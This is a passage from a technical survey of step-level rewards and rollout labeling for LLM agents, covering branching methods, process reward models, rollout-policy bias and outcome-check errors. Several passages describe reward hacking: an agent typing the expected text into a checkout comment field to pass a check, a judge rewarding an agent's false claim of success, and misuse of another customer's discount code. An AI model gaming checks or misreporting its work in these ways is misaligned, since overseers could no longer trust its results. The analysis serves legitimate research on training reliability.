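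The choice of branch points mattered more than branching itself. With the same budget on WebShop, He and colleagues found:

| Where the system branches | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (13 independent runs) | 62.4% |
| At the most certain steps | 60.8% |
| At random steps | 64.5% |
| At equally spaced steps | 65.2% |
| At the most uncertain steps | 67.8% |
| Where a separate value network predicts the largest differences | 68.4% |

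Random branching gained 2.1 points over no branching, and choosing by entropy gained another 3.3. The paper gives a theoretical argument for using as many branch points as possible with two siblings at each, but two siblings reached only 64.8%, compared with 67.8% for four and 67.9% for eight. WebShop runs are short, so with twelve branch points, much of the budget probably goes to steps where the choice of action doesn't affect the outcome.

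Entropy is an imperfect guide because an agent can be uncertain about things that don't matter, such as which of two wordings to use for the same query. In *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (CBPO), Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) therefore use entropy only to propose branch points. CBPO then measures how much rewards differ among branches from the same point. It enlarges the credits at that point if the difference is greater than usual for the batch and shrinks them if it is smaller, without changing their signs. The copied history in each branch gets no training signal of its own, so a history with four branches isn't counted five times.

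With 16 runs per problem, Qwen3-1.7B trained with CBPO averaged 53.2 on five search benchmarks, compared with 45.7 for GRPO and 50.2 for GiGPO. On five mathematics benchmarks it averaged 66.0%, compared with 62.1% for GRPO and 63.1% for GiGPO. Removing the adjustment for differing rewards lowered the mathematics average by 3.0 points, but nearly all of this drop came from four problems in two contests of 30 problems each. The agents used web search and Python. CBPO restores only the conversation, which is enough for looking things up but not for tasks that change the environment.

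A process reward model (PRM) can also choose which runs to branch. In *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) start four runs of each software-repair task and pause them every 13 steps. At each pause, a PRM scores the unfinished runs. The system branches the two highest-scoring runs into two continuations each, stops any that score far below the median, and lets the others continue. Training then uses the outcome check's results, so the agent gets no direct reward for high PRM scores.

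Qwen3-4B solved 27.2% of SWE-bench Verified after this training, compared with 22.2% after GRPO and 24.8% when the system branched at random. The lead over random branching is 12 tasks out of 500. Pausing every 15 steps instead of 13 lowered the result to 23.4%, which is worse than random branching.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that giving promising runs more continuations introduces some bias. The group's average no longer estimates how often the agent succeeds from the start, because good beginnings count more than once. The PRM also affects training because the system keeps the runs it stopped and treats them as failures, although some might have recovered. If the PRM misjudges a run, the agent learns to avoid steps that were fine. Keeping these runs still raised the result from 25.8% to 27.2%, so most of them would probably have failed anyway.

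### Branching to find successes

Comparing siblings is useless if they all fail. This is common on long software tasks, because one wrong edit after hours of good work can cause the tests to fail. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses branching to turn failed runs into successful ones that the agent can learn from.

SPROUT saves the whole disk and the agent's context after every step. Because it doesn't save memory, it forbids background processes so that nothing is running between steps. When a run fails, the same model that generated it reads the transcript and test results and picks a step to return to. The model also writes the first step of the new branch as a hint, with some reasoning and a command that could plausibly have come next. The system restores the saved state, executes the hint step, and lets the agent continue without further help.

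An earlier design put the advice in a message to the agent. The agent tended to quote the message and refer to tests it wasn't supposed to know about, which made the run a poor training example. A step written in the agent's own voice shows fewer signs of the feedback it was based on.

For training, each task gets eight attempts: two from the start and three branches from each of those. If at least one of the first two succeeds, the branches continue without a hint. If both fail, they all begin with one. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B in this way and compared it with GRPO using eight independent runs:

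| | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Time per training update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% | – |
| GRPO | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% | 3.77 hours |
| SPROUT | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% | 2.28 hours |

The 39.5% time saving is roughly what shared histories should provide. If the branches start halfway through on average, two full runs and six half runs take 37.5% fewer steps than eight full runs.

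The gains in success are harder to interpret. GRPO made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks, which accounts for part of SPROUT's lead. Compared with the untrained model, SPROUT gained 21.6, 3.5 and 14.6 points. The 3.5-point gain amounts to four tasks on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. SPROUT also used hints based on the details of failed tests, information that GRPO didn't have. A GRPO run with similar hints at the start of each task would have helped to separate the effect of the feedback from that of branching.

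In a test without training, SPROUT with GPT-5.6 Luna solved 85.8% of DeepSWE tasks by branching from failed attempts and giving hints. When it restored the same kinds of states but gave no hint, it solved 49.6%. First attempts alone solved 46.0% in a related experiment, so returning to an earlier state and trying again without a hint added little. This agrees with the Daytona study, in which fresh attempts beat branching from snapshots. When SPROUT kept the hints but revealed only that the attempt had failed, without details of the failed tests, it solved 53.1%.

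These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect somewhat, because some of the difference may come from running fewer branches. The full method ran 325 branches, the version without hints ran 183, and the version without test details ran 153, even though the last two had more unsolved tasks left. But four independent attempts at each task solved 68.1%, so unguided branching was still a poor use of compute here.

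SPROUT collects successes and does not estimate the value of steps. The agent's success rate after a hint isn't its success rate from the restored state, because the hint comes from a model that has seen the test results. The credit rule doesn't correct for this. When both first runs fail, a successful branch gets a credit of 1 and a failed branch gets 0, regardless of how its sibling branches did. The first successful branch also passes its full credit to all the steps it inherited, including any mistakes that the hint repaired. In the other groups, SPROUT compares each attempt with the average of all eight, so a branch from a good state gets credit for an advantage it started with.

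The two purposes also call for different uses of rollouts. A value estimate needs independent rollouts from one state, whereas SPROUT does better when it runs branches one after another and reviews the failures again before each one. In a single round, eight branches solved 76.1% of the DeepSWE tasks and 32 solved 77.9%. Eight rounds of one branch each solved 91.2% and used fewer tokens than either single-round setup.

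## Bias from the policy that plays the rollouts

A step label estimates how often one particular model, with its prompt, temperature and step limit, succeeds from a given point, so it depends on the rollout policy. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna solved far more tasks from the same kind of restored states with SPROUT's hints than without them.

Suppose a policy μ plays the rollouts, and developers want to use the labels for an agent π. The error in a label then has two parts:

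label − Q^π(s, a) = [label − Q^μ(s, a)] + [Q^μ(s, a) − Q^π(s, a)]

The first bracket is sampling noise, which shrinks as μ plays more rollouts. The second is bias, which does not depend on the number of rollouts.

### A weak policy can reverse a ranking

Suppose an agent on the shop's start page can either open an advanced search form or browse by category. The form works better for an agent that can fill it in correctly, but a weak agent usually gets the fields wrong and finds nothing.

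| Action | Strong agent succeeds | Weak agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the advanced search | 90% | 10% |
| Browses the categories | 60% | 40% |

If the weak agent plays eight rollouts after each action, browsing gets the higher label 88% of the time and the advanced search 4% of the time. With 32 rollouts, browsing gets the higher label more than 99% of the time. This order is wrong for the strong agent, and extra rollouts make it more likely. With eight rollouts, the label for the advanced search has a standard error of about 0.11 but a bias of −0.80.

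The ranking is correct for the weak agent, which should browse. But training on these labels can hold the agent back, even if every label is accurate for it at the time. As the agent learns to avoid the form, it gets less practice filling it in, so it may never become good enough for the form to be worth opening.

### A strong policy can hide an error

If the agent opens the wrong product, a strong rollout policy might go back and succeed 85% of the time, compared with 90% after opening the right product. By the formula given earlier, each action would need about 350 rollouts before the gap equals two standard errors. With eight rollouts per action, the right click scores higher in 46% of comparisons, ties in 30% and scores lower in 24%. A weaker policy that seldom corrects the mistake might succeed 50% of the time after the right click and 15% after the wrong one, so about 14 rollouts per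 action would be enough.

The small gap is accurate for the strong agent, which loses little by misclicking, but misleading for the weaker agent, because the same mistake removes most of its chance of success. Discounting helps a little. If going back takes two extra steps, a discount of 0.95 per step lowers the label after the wrong click from 0.85 to 0.77, which widens the gap from 0.05 to 0.13.

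An ideal policy would recover from every mistake that was still repairable. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses a standard close to this on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that scores agents by the final state of a database. For each failed run, it looks for the earliest database change after which the task's reference actions can no longer produce the required result. This requires no rollout policy or model calls. But most of the failed runs contained no such change, because the agent had left something undone instead of doing something irreparable. Labels from an ideal policy would be near 1 throughout most of these failed runs.

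### Tasks on which every label is zero

On a hard task, a weak policy may fail from every state, so even steps that brought the agent much closer to the goal get labels and advantages of zero. Extra rollouts help only if the policy has some chance of success. If it succeeds in one of every thousand attempts on average, the probability that 200 rollouts all fail is still 82%.

Switching to a stronger model for such questions, as Sun and colleagues did in *ReARTeR*, produces usable labels for more of them, but a label of 0.5 is then the original model's success rate on some questions and the stronger model's on others. The dataset can therefore contain good labels both for search queries that the original model could use and for queries that only the stronger model can follow up.

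Sun and colleagues discard the questions that neither model answers correctly, so the PRM's training data contains no examples from them, although the agent may need the most guidance there. The sorting also depends partly on chance. With eight initial rollouts, a question that the original model answers correctly 5% of the time has a 66% chance of producing no successes and going to the stronger model.

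Sun and colleagues also found that their PRM was less accurate on early steps, which they attribute to the greater uncertainty at that stage. When the agent is in use, they play a few steps ahead and adjust the score of the current step, rₜ, toward that of the next:

rₜ ← rₜ + α(rₜ₊₁ − rₜ)

The parameter α sets how far the score moves. Looking ahead reduces uncertainty about what comes next, but it still relies on the same agent's continuations and the same PRM. Early labels are probably the most exposed to policy bias, since the rollout policy makes nearly all the decisions after them. By contrast, the label for clicking "Buy" doesn't depend on the rollout policy.

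### Label errors in mathematics

The best evidence on policy bias comes from mathematics, where researchers can compare rollout labels with human judgments of each line. Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, trained the same 7B reward model separately on three kinds of step labels: those from rollouts, those from a 72B language model judging each step, and those from people. They tested the resulting models on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there isn't one. The score (F1) is high only if the model does both well.

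| Source of labels | Training examples | F1, grade-school problems | F1, Omni-MATH (hardest set) | F1, average of four sets | Correct answers when choosing among eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Among rollout, judge and human labels, rollout labels were the best on easy problems and by far the worst on hard ones. On Omni-MATH, the reward model trained on rollout labels accepted only 54.4% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 95.4% for the one trained on the judge's labels. This would be expected if the rollout policy often fails on hard problems even after correct steps. The rollout and judge labels covered the same solutions, but the human labels covered a different set, so the comparison with them is less controlled.

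The order is different in the last column, which shows how well the reward models chose among eight complete solutions. The one trained on rollouts did slightly better than the other two, but all three did worse than a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues argue that this test is too lenient, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. For agents it may be the more relevant test, since a user who wants blackout shades cares more about getting them than about whether each click was sound.

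Each rollout label already estimates the chance of eventual success, so multiplying the scores of all the steps in a solution counts that chance repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that, with reward models trained on rollout labels, using only the last step's score selected better solutions. With models trained on human or judge labels, the product or the minimum of the step scores worked better.

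*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) ran eight rollouts per step with each of four small models on ProcessBench's 3,400 human-labeled solutions, then compared the first step with no successful rollouts to the first step that people had marked wrong. The rollouts tended to place the error too early on problems the model rarely solved. They also placed it too late on some problems, because the model could repair the first mistake and failed only after more had accumulated. These late detections occurred most often on problems the model usually solved in the case of the stronger Qwen model, but were spread more evenly for the weaker Llama model.

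A larger rollout policy did not reliably agree better with people. When Xie and colleagues compared labels for mathematical steps, a general 32B model agreed with human judgments on 63.1% of steps and a 1.5B model specialized in mathematics agreed on 65.5%. *GenPRM* varies the number of rollouts with the difficulty of the problem, partly because its model often fails on hard problems even after a correct step. However, extra rollouts don't raise the model's success rate.

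### Correcting the labels afterwards

To get similar labels from strong and weak policies, Ding and colleagues divided each label by the policy's success rate from the start of the problem and capped the result at 1. They also avoided problems that the rollout policy seldom solved, and used softer labels for the steps just before an apparent error. In mathematics, with a 1.5B rollout policy, the three changes together raised the reward model's ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1. The gain from the division alone was probably much smaller.

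Dividing all the labels for a task by the same number can't correct a reversed ranking. In the advanced search example, suppose each agent chooses between the two actions at random, so that the weak agent succeeds 25% of the time from the start and the strong one 75%. The weak agent's corrected labels are 0.4 for the advanced search and 1 for browsing, while the strong agent's are 1 and 0.8. The two sets of labels still rank the actions in opposite orders. Capping labels at 1 can also erase real differences. If the success rate from the start is 0.8, labels of 0.85 and 0.90 both become 1.

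Xie and colleagues instead correct for rollouts that recover from a mistake. A language model reads each successful rollout, and if the rollout explicitly fixes the step being labeled, they count that rollout as a failure for the step. This raised the rollout labels' agreement with human labels from 61–67% to 67–71%. It also raised the average ProcessBench score of a reward model trained on the rollout labels from 30.4 to 44.3.

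This correction makes sense for judging whether a line of a proof is right, but it would distort the value of a click. If every success after opening the wrong product involves going back, the label falls from 0.85 to 0, the same as for buying the wrong product. Training on such labels wouldn't teach an agent to prefer mistakes it can undo. Developers who want to find misclicks could record recoveries separately and leave the success rate unchanged.

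### What the evidence says about agents

For an agent, the chance of eventual success usually matters more than whether a step is correct in itself, so much of what is measured as error in mathematics would not be an error on a website. But a policy can still fail after a good step or recover from a bad one, and agents probably differ even more in which tools and forms they can use than models differ in mathematical ability.

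Few studies have tested this bias directly on agents. IPR's labels agreed more often with a separate scoring rule when a better model played the rollouts, but that rule was also rough. AgentRM's reward model, trained on an 8B agent's rollouts, helped a 70B agent overall but badly hurt a 14B agent on ToolQuery. A reversed ranking could explain the ToolQuery result, but so could the reward model's poor generalization to an unfamiliar task.

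Work on diagnosing failures comes closer, because some of it restores a state and lets an agent play on:

- *ReplayRCA* (2026) treats a diagnosis as correct if replacing the suspect action makes the agent succeed.
- *Lost in Recovery* (2026) returns computer-use agents to a state before their mistake and tests whether at least one of several continuations completes the task.
- Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, changes one step, reruns the rest under the same policy and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Shah checked the method on synthetic examples with known causes.

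All three measures depend on which agent continues the task. A correction that lets a strong agent succeed may not help a weak one, so a diagnosis that is right for one agent could be wrong for another.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) found few studies that restore a working intermediate state and continue with the same agent. It argues that anyone who blames a failure on an agent's history should run such a test, changing only the suspected part of the history. It also describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark that produced 12,326 labels by replaying the start of a run exactly and then inserting one error. Inserted errors like these could show how often a strong rollout policy hides a known mistake by recovering from it.

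Human labels could also help. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts independently labeled each run by tool-using agents and agreed on 89.1% of steps. But even a perfect match with those labels wouldn't show that a rollout label predicts an agent's success. A more informative test would be to restore a few hundred states, have a weak and a strong agent play many rollouts after the same pairs of actions, and count how often the two agents' rankings of those actions differ by more than chance. That would measure how common cases like the advanced search are on real tasks.

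### Why the advantages of a poor policy can still be useful

Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy give a valid reward for training, so even a policy that ranks actions badly can provide one. The cancellation behind their proof, described earlier for deterministic environments, also holds in stochastic ones.

Take a run that passes through states s₁ to s_T and ends with outcome R. If V is the value under the rollout policy μ, the changes in value over the run add up to

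[V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + [V(s₃) − V(s₂)] + … + [R − V(s_T)] = R − V(s₁)

In a deterministic environment, each bracket is an advantage. On an unpredictable site, the value of the next page may be higher or lower than the action value because of luck, but Q(s, a) is by definition the average over that luck. The differences therefore average zero whichever agent chooses the actions. If J is a policy's average outcome from the start of the task, then for any agent π,

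expected sum of μ's advantages under π = J(π) − J(μ)

J(μ) is the same for every agent being compared, so the agent with the highest sum also has the best average outcome, even if μ almost always fails.

The guarantee is weaker when the advantages come from a trained model. If the model has a root-mean-square error of ε on its training data and a run has H steps, an agent that perfectly maximizes the learned reward can fall short of the best possible outcome by up to 2H√C × ε. Here C measures how much more often some policy might visit a state and take a particular action there than that state and action appear together in the data. If the advanced search form rarely appears in the data, C is large and the guarantee is of little use.

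The theorem also doesn't help us choose a good rollout policy. The intermediate values cancel whatever they are, so in a deterministic environment we could assign each state an arbitrary fixed number, use the differences as step rewards and still preserve the best policy. RewardFlow's potentials cancel in the same way. A good rollout policy can still help the agent learn more quickly and reliably.

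A developer can also easily break this cancellation by accident. Suppose opening the wrong product lowers the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.2 and going back restores it. The two advantages are −0.4 and +0.4, so the detour adds no net reward. If the developer replaces negative advantages with zero to avoid punishing exploration, each detour adds 0.4, and the agent can collect more reward by repeating the detour than by buying the shades.

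### Why the best label at one step can mislead

Jia and colleagues use a two-step task to prove that Q can fail as a reward. The task can be restated as a shopping task. On the start page, the agent either opens the advanced search or browses a category. In the advanced search, filling in the size leads to a perfect purchase, which scores 1, and leaving it blank scores 0. In the category, comparing products scores 2/3 and buying the first product scores 1/2.

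The rollout policy always opens the advanced search and leaves the size blank. If it lands in the category, it buys the first product. Its rollouts give the following totals:

| Route | Sum of Q values | Sum of advantages | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced search, fills in the size | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Advanced search, leaves it blank | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Category, compares products | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | 2/3 |
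| Category, buys the first product | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 | 1/2 |

An agent that maximizes the sum of Q values compares products in the category and scores 2/3, while one that maximizes the sum of advantages fills in the size and scores 1. The sums of advantages equal the actual scores here because the rollout policy scores zero from the start.

But on the start page alone, the advantage of browsing is 1/2 and that of the advanced search is 0. An agent that picks the action with the best label will browse, whether the labels are Q values or advantages. The label for the advanced search is low because the rollout policy makes poor use of it afterward. The theorem avoids this problem only because it applies to the whole run, in which the agent can earn the missing credit at the next step by filling in the size.

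Many of the systems described earlier compare actions one step at a time, so standard reinforcement learning theory gives them only a weaker guarantee. If the labels are exact, an agent that picks the best-labeled action in every state does at least as well as the rollout policy. In the example, it scores 2/3, compared with 0 for the rollout policy. But if the agent was already better than the rollout policy, following the labels may make it worse. In the earlier example, the strong agent would follow the weak agent's labels and switch from a route with a 90% chance of success to one with a 60% chance.

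### Stronger, newer and mixed policies

A stronger rollout policy is the obvious remedy when every label is zero. It can also correct a reversed ranking if the agent is likely to acquire the same skills soon. Its main drawback is crediting steps for opportunities the agent can't use. This is why the critical-step method described earlier took alternative actions from Claude but had the 8B agent finish the task.

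Steps that accomplish nothing can also get high Q values when a strong policy plays the rollouts. Setlur and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with such values in mathematics, and the models learned only to rephrase the question. A capable policy can solve the problem just as well after a rephrasing, so the step gets a high label. On a website, scrolling up and down might get a high label for the same reason. Advantages would avoid this, because a step that doesn't change the chance of success has an advantage of zero.

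Relabeling as the agent improves keeps the labels relevant to its current abilities. In the two-step example, one more round solves the problem. After learning from the first labels, the agent fills in the size whenever it reaches the form. New rollouts by this agent give the advanced search a label of 1 and browsing a label of 2/3, so the agent chooses correctly. But this works only if training includes the form page. An agent that has stopped opening the form and trains only on its own runs may never learn to fill it in. Starting some rollouts from saved states on neglected routes would give it that practice, but every round would need more rollouts.

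Mixing in another policy can make training steadier, as it did when Choudhury averaged the PRM's labels with an older agent's advantages. In theory, a weighted average of two policies' advantages is as safe a reward as either one alone, because both sums cancel in the same way. But mixing doesn't necessarily improve the ranking. In the advanced search example, averaging the strong and weak agents' labels gives 0.5 for both actions, so they are tied.

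### A separate policy for measuring progress

Setlur and colleagues take the idea of a separate rollout policy furthest. They call it the *prover* and use it only to measure progress, while the agent still learns from its own outcomes. The reward for a step is

Q^π(s, a) + α × A^μ(s, a)

where π is the agent, μ is the prover and α sets the weight of the prover's opinion. If the prover is the agent itself, the second term adds nothing new. Standard reinforcement learning already credits actions by the agent's own advantage, so the extra term merely makes each update larger. In practice, rollout estimates of that advantage may still be less noisy than what the training method would otherwise use, as in VinePPO.

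A useful prover's advantages must differ clearly among the actions the agent tends to take, and they mustn't conflict too much with the agent's own advantages. A very weak prover fails from nearly every state and a very strong one succeeds from nearly every state, so neither distinguishes good steps from bad ones. If the strong agent in the advanced search example is the one in training, the weak agent fails the second condition because the two disagree about which action is better.

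A simple way to make a stronger prover is to let the agent try K times from each state and count a success if any attempt works. If the agent's success rate is p, the prover's is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

| Prover | After an action with p = 0.1 | After an action with p = 0.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

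Four attempts widen the gap between the actions, and 32 nearly close it. Setlur and colleagues likewise found that a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32 in a search with Gemma 2B, a small open model. But this kind of prover never changes which of two actions from the same state ranks higher, because the formula always gives the higher value to the action with the higher p. For the weak agent, four attempts raise success rates of 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.34 and 0.87, so browsing still ranks higher. Correcting that ranking requires a prover with different skills.

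The strongest model available was not always the best prover, so developers have to find a good one by trial. In searches with Gemma models of three sizes, the 9B prover worked best for the 2B model and the 27B prover for the 9B model, but the 9B prover worked better than the 27B prover for the 27B model. In reinforcement learning, the 2B prover was the better of the two tested for both the 2B and the 9B model. Both models soon became stronger than the provers, but the fixed reward models trained on the provers' rollouts continued to help, and both models ended more than 7 percentage points more accurate than with outcome rewards alone. This suggests that developers need not relabel after every improvement, at least in mathematics.

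In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) labeled the same 80,000 mathematical solutions twice, once with an 8B model's rollouts alone and once with a 1.5B prover's advantages added. Adding the prover raised the reward model's score on PRMBench, a test of finding errors in individual steps, from 38.8 to 49.6. When the reward models helped choose answers to MATH problems, accuracy rose only from 45.4% to 47.2%. Labeling with the prover took 2.38 times as many generated tokens, and they didn't test whether using the extra tokens for more ordinary rollouts would have worked as well.

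Their method needs no repeated rollouts. It labels a step by how much the step raises the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, relative to some wrong answers. It scored 58.8 on PRMBench while generating 2% as many tokens as ordinary rollouts. But the labels still depend on the model that supplies the probabilities, and the method needs a known answer in text form. It would be hard to use for many shopping tasks, because they accept several products and the outcome may depend on what the agent did to the site.

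For web agents, a prover would need its own live rollouts from the restored states, in addition to the agent's ordinary runs. Developers can estimate the best-of-4 version from the agent's existing rollouts, but it doesn't correct any of the reversed rankings.

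## What step labels inherit from the final check

Even with a well-chosen rollout policy, a step label is only as good as the outcome check, because the label is computed from the check's results on finished runs and not from an assessment of the step itself. Suppose an agent shopping for blackout shades finds a discount code in another customer's private message and uses it. If the runs continued from that point usually end with the agent buying the right shades within budget, using the code gets a high label. The check works as designed but misses the misuse of the code, because it only covers what the agent bought.

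Checks do make errors, though, and these also affect the labels.

### How the check's errors change a label

Let p be the true success rate after a step. Let a be the false-pass rate, the share of failed rollouts that the check accepts, and b the false-fail rate, the share of successful rollouts that it rejects. On average, the label is then

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the labels of 0.75 and 0.375 from the earlier example become 0.625 and 0.3625. Their order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 0.375 to about 0.26. Errors of this kind multiply every gap by 1 − a − b, which is 0.7 here, so telling two actions apart takes about twice as many rollouts. The order reverses only if a + b is greater than 1.

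Some ways of using the labels are less robust to the check's errors. Under the "any success" rule, a step from which success is impossible gets a good label 57% of the time with eight rollouts and 81% of the time with 16. The errors can also change labels based on ratios. If a step lowers the success rate from 0.5 to 0.2, the ratio is 0.4, and the threshold of 0.5 that Sun, Du and colleagues used would count the step as wrong. With the check's errors, the two rates become 0.45 and 0.24, so the ratio rises to 0.53 and the step passes.

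The formula also doesn't show how the errors are spread across tasks. A false-fail rate of 0.2 could mean that the check rejects a fifth of the correct solutions on every task, or that it rejects all of them on one task in five. If it rejects every correct solution to a task, every step label on that task is zero unless a wrong solution passes, and running more rollouts doesn't help.

Training can tolerate a fair amount of random error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short Python programs while deliberately corrupting the test results. In the main experiment, they sometimes inverted the results of all attempts at a problem together. Final performance stayed within about one percentage point of normal when they did this up to 20% of the time and within about two points at 30%, but fell substantially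 at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, since the 95% interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points.

The paper's title is more optimistic than this evidence allows. Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so the model never had a consistent mistake to exploit, whereas real checks tend to make the same mistake every time.

### Steps that set up a false pass

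Suppose the final check searches the account's order history for the text "66 x 66 blackout shades". The agent has put the wrong size in the cart, but the checkout page has a comment field whose contents appear in the order history. If a rollout types that text into the field and places the order, it passes the check and counts as a success in the step's label, even though the order is wrong.

| Next step | True success rate | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Average label |
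|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes back to pick the right size | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Types the requested description into the comment field | 0 | 0.95 | – | 0.95 |

The second label correctly predicts the result of the check, so extra rollouts only make the wrong ranking more certain. A trained PRM can also overrate a step, as Choudhury's did, but new runs in the environment revealed that error. New runs would not reveal the error here, because they would also pass the check.

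The same kind of error can penalize good work. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a software task whose tests require the wrong result from an operator called "is not one of". The value 3 is not in the test's list, so the operator should return true, but the test requires false. Rollouts would give a low label to an edit that implements the operator correctly and a higher one to an edit that keeps the bug.

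OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes another case, in which the tests import a function named `get_annotation` that the task description never mentions. A working fix that uses a different name fails the tests, so an agent trained on step labels from this task would learn to guess the name.

### How often checks for web agents are wrong

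*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed audit of web agents. Six experts reviewed 1,302 runs on five benchmarks. The benchmarks' rules accepted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful, so b was about 44%. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

Of the runs that the rules accepted, 83.8% were real successes. The false-pass rate, a, also depends on the true success rate, which varied from 0% to 55% across agents and benchmarks. If that rate was 30% overall, a was about 5%. The table makes the same assumption for a GPT-4o judge that read the same runs. The last two rows cover coding benchmarks and come from an audit by the data company Datacurve, as reported in VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*.

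| Outcome check | False-pass rate (a) | False-fail rate (b) | Share of each gap that remains (1 − a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of five web benchmarks | about 5% | 44% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o as a judge on the same runs | about 15% | 17% | 0.68 |
| SWE-Bench Pro tests | 8.5% | 24% | 0.68 |
| DeepSWE tests | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.99 |

Lù and colleagues warn against training on the judges' verdicts because about 30% or more of the runs that each judge accepted were failures. But by the formula, the GPT-4o judge preserves more of the gap between two actions than the rules do if the true success rate is below about one half. This advantage depends on the judge's errors being unrelated to the step, and some of them clearly weren't. In one run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the claim. With such a judge, rollouts could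 reward a step for making a false claim.

The rules' errors also depended on how the agent behaved. On WebArena, the experts put GPT-4o's success rate at 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL's at 33.3%, but the rules put them at 25.6% and 29.5%. A check that ranks two agents in the wrong order can probably misrank two actions as well.

Later audits found lower but still substantial error rates. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed GPT-5.5 runs marked as failures on 165 tasks under four settings, and found that the check had rejected between 15.5% and 24.6% of the real successes. In one comparison, raising the step limit from 15 to 25 seemed to reduce successes from 49 to 43. After human correction, the counts were 58 and 57, so nearly all of the apparent drop came from the check's errors.

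The error rate varies widely between benchmarks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 10.7% were successes and another 4.7% came from broken tasks. WebArena had wrongly failed 5 of its 23 runs in this sample, while WorkArena, which checks specific records in business software, had wrongly failed none of its 24. These figures are shares of recorded failures, so they can't be used as b in the formula.

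Final checks can be made more accurate. *WebArena Verified* audited all 812 WebArena tasks, replaced simple text matching with comparisons suited to each type of answer, and added checks of the server's data. This reduced false fails by about 11% for the one agent tested. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a model-based judge with a false-pass rate near zero, compared with at least 45% and at least 22% for two earlier judges. The new judge agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other.

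### How often software tests are wrong

Software tests have accepted many wrong solutions, even though they seem more objective. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, and these rejected 19.78% of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. In one task, a password had to be converted to text before use, but the original test only tried passwords that were already text, so 25 faulty patches passed.

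The false-pass rate is the share of wrong patches that pass, so it is higher than 19.78%, which is the share of passing patches that are wrong. Under the stronger tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If those tests are right, the agent left at least 37.8% of its tasks unsolved, and the original tests had passed 16.6 points of that, or 44%. This estimate would be too high if the stronger tests reject some correct patches. An earlier audit, *UTBoost* (2025), found only 169 wrong patches among those that had passed, which suggests that the count depends heavily on how thoroughly the auditors check.

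OpenAI looked mainly for the opposite error. It reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. These problems were unusually difficult, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because incomplete fixes can pass.

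Datacurve's figures for SWE-Bench Pro, 8.5% and 24%, are close to the values of a and b in the example above. They come from 30 randomly chosen tasks, and a language model decided which patches were correct, so they are rough estimates. The much lower rates for DeepSWE suggest that developers can largely avoid these errors.

A low average error rate in the final check is less reassuring once training begins. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the checks for 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 accept a deliberately corrupted output. Ordinary agents may never produce those outputs, but if an agent produces one by chance during training, the reward makes such outputs more common.

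Errors in training tasks matter more for labeling than errors in benchmarks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a practical way to find false fails in SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks. Two models flag test requirements that the task description doesn't support. For each flagged requirement, a coding agent writes a patch that follows the description but differs from the official solution in that detail, then runs the tests. The audit counts an error only if the tests reject such a patch. Engineers could run this audit once per task before running thousands of rollouts.

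### Judging a step on its merits

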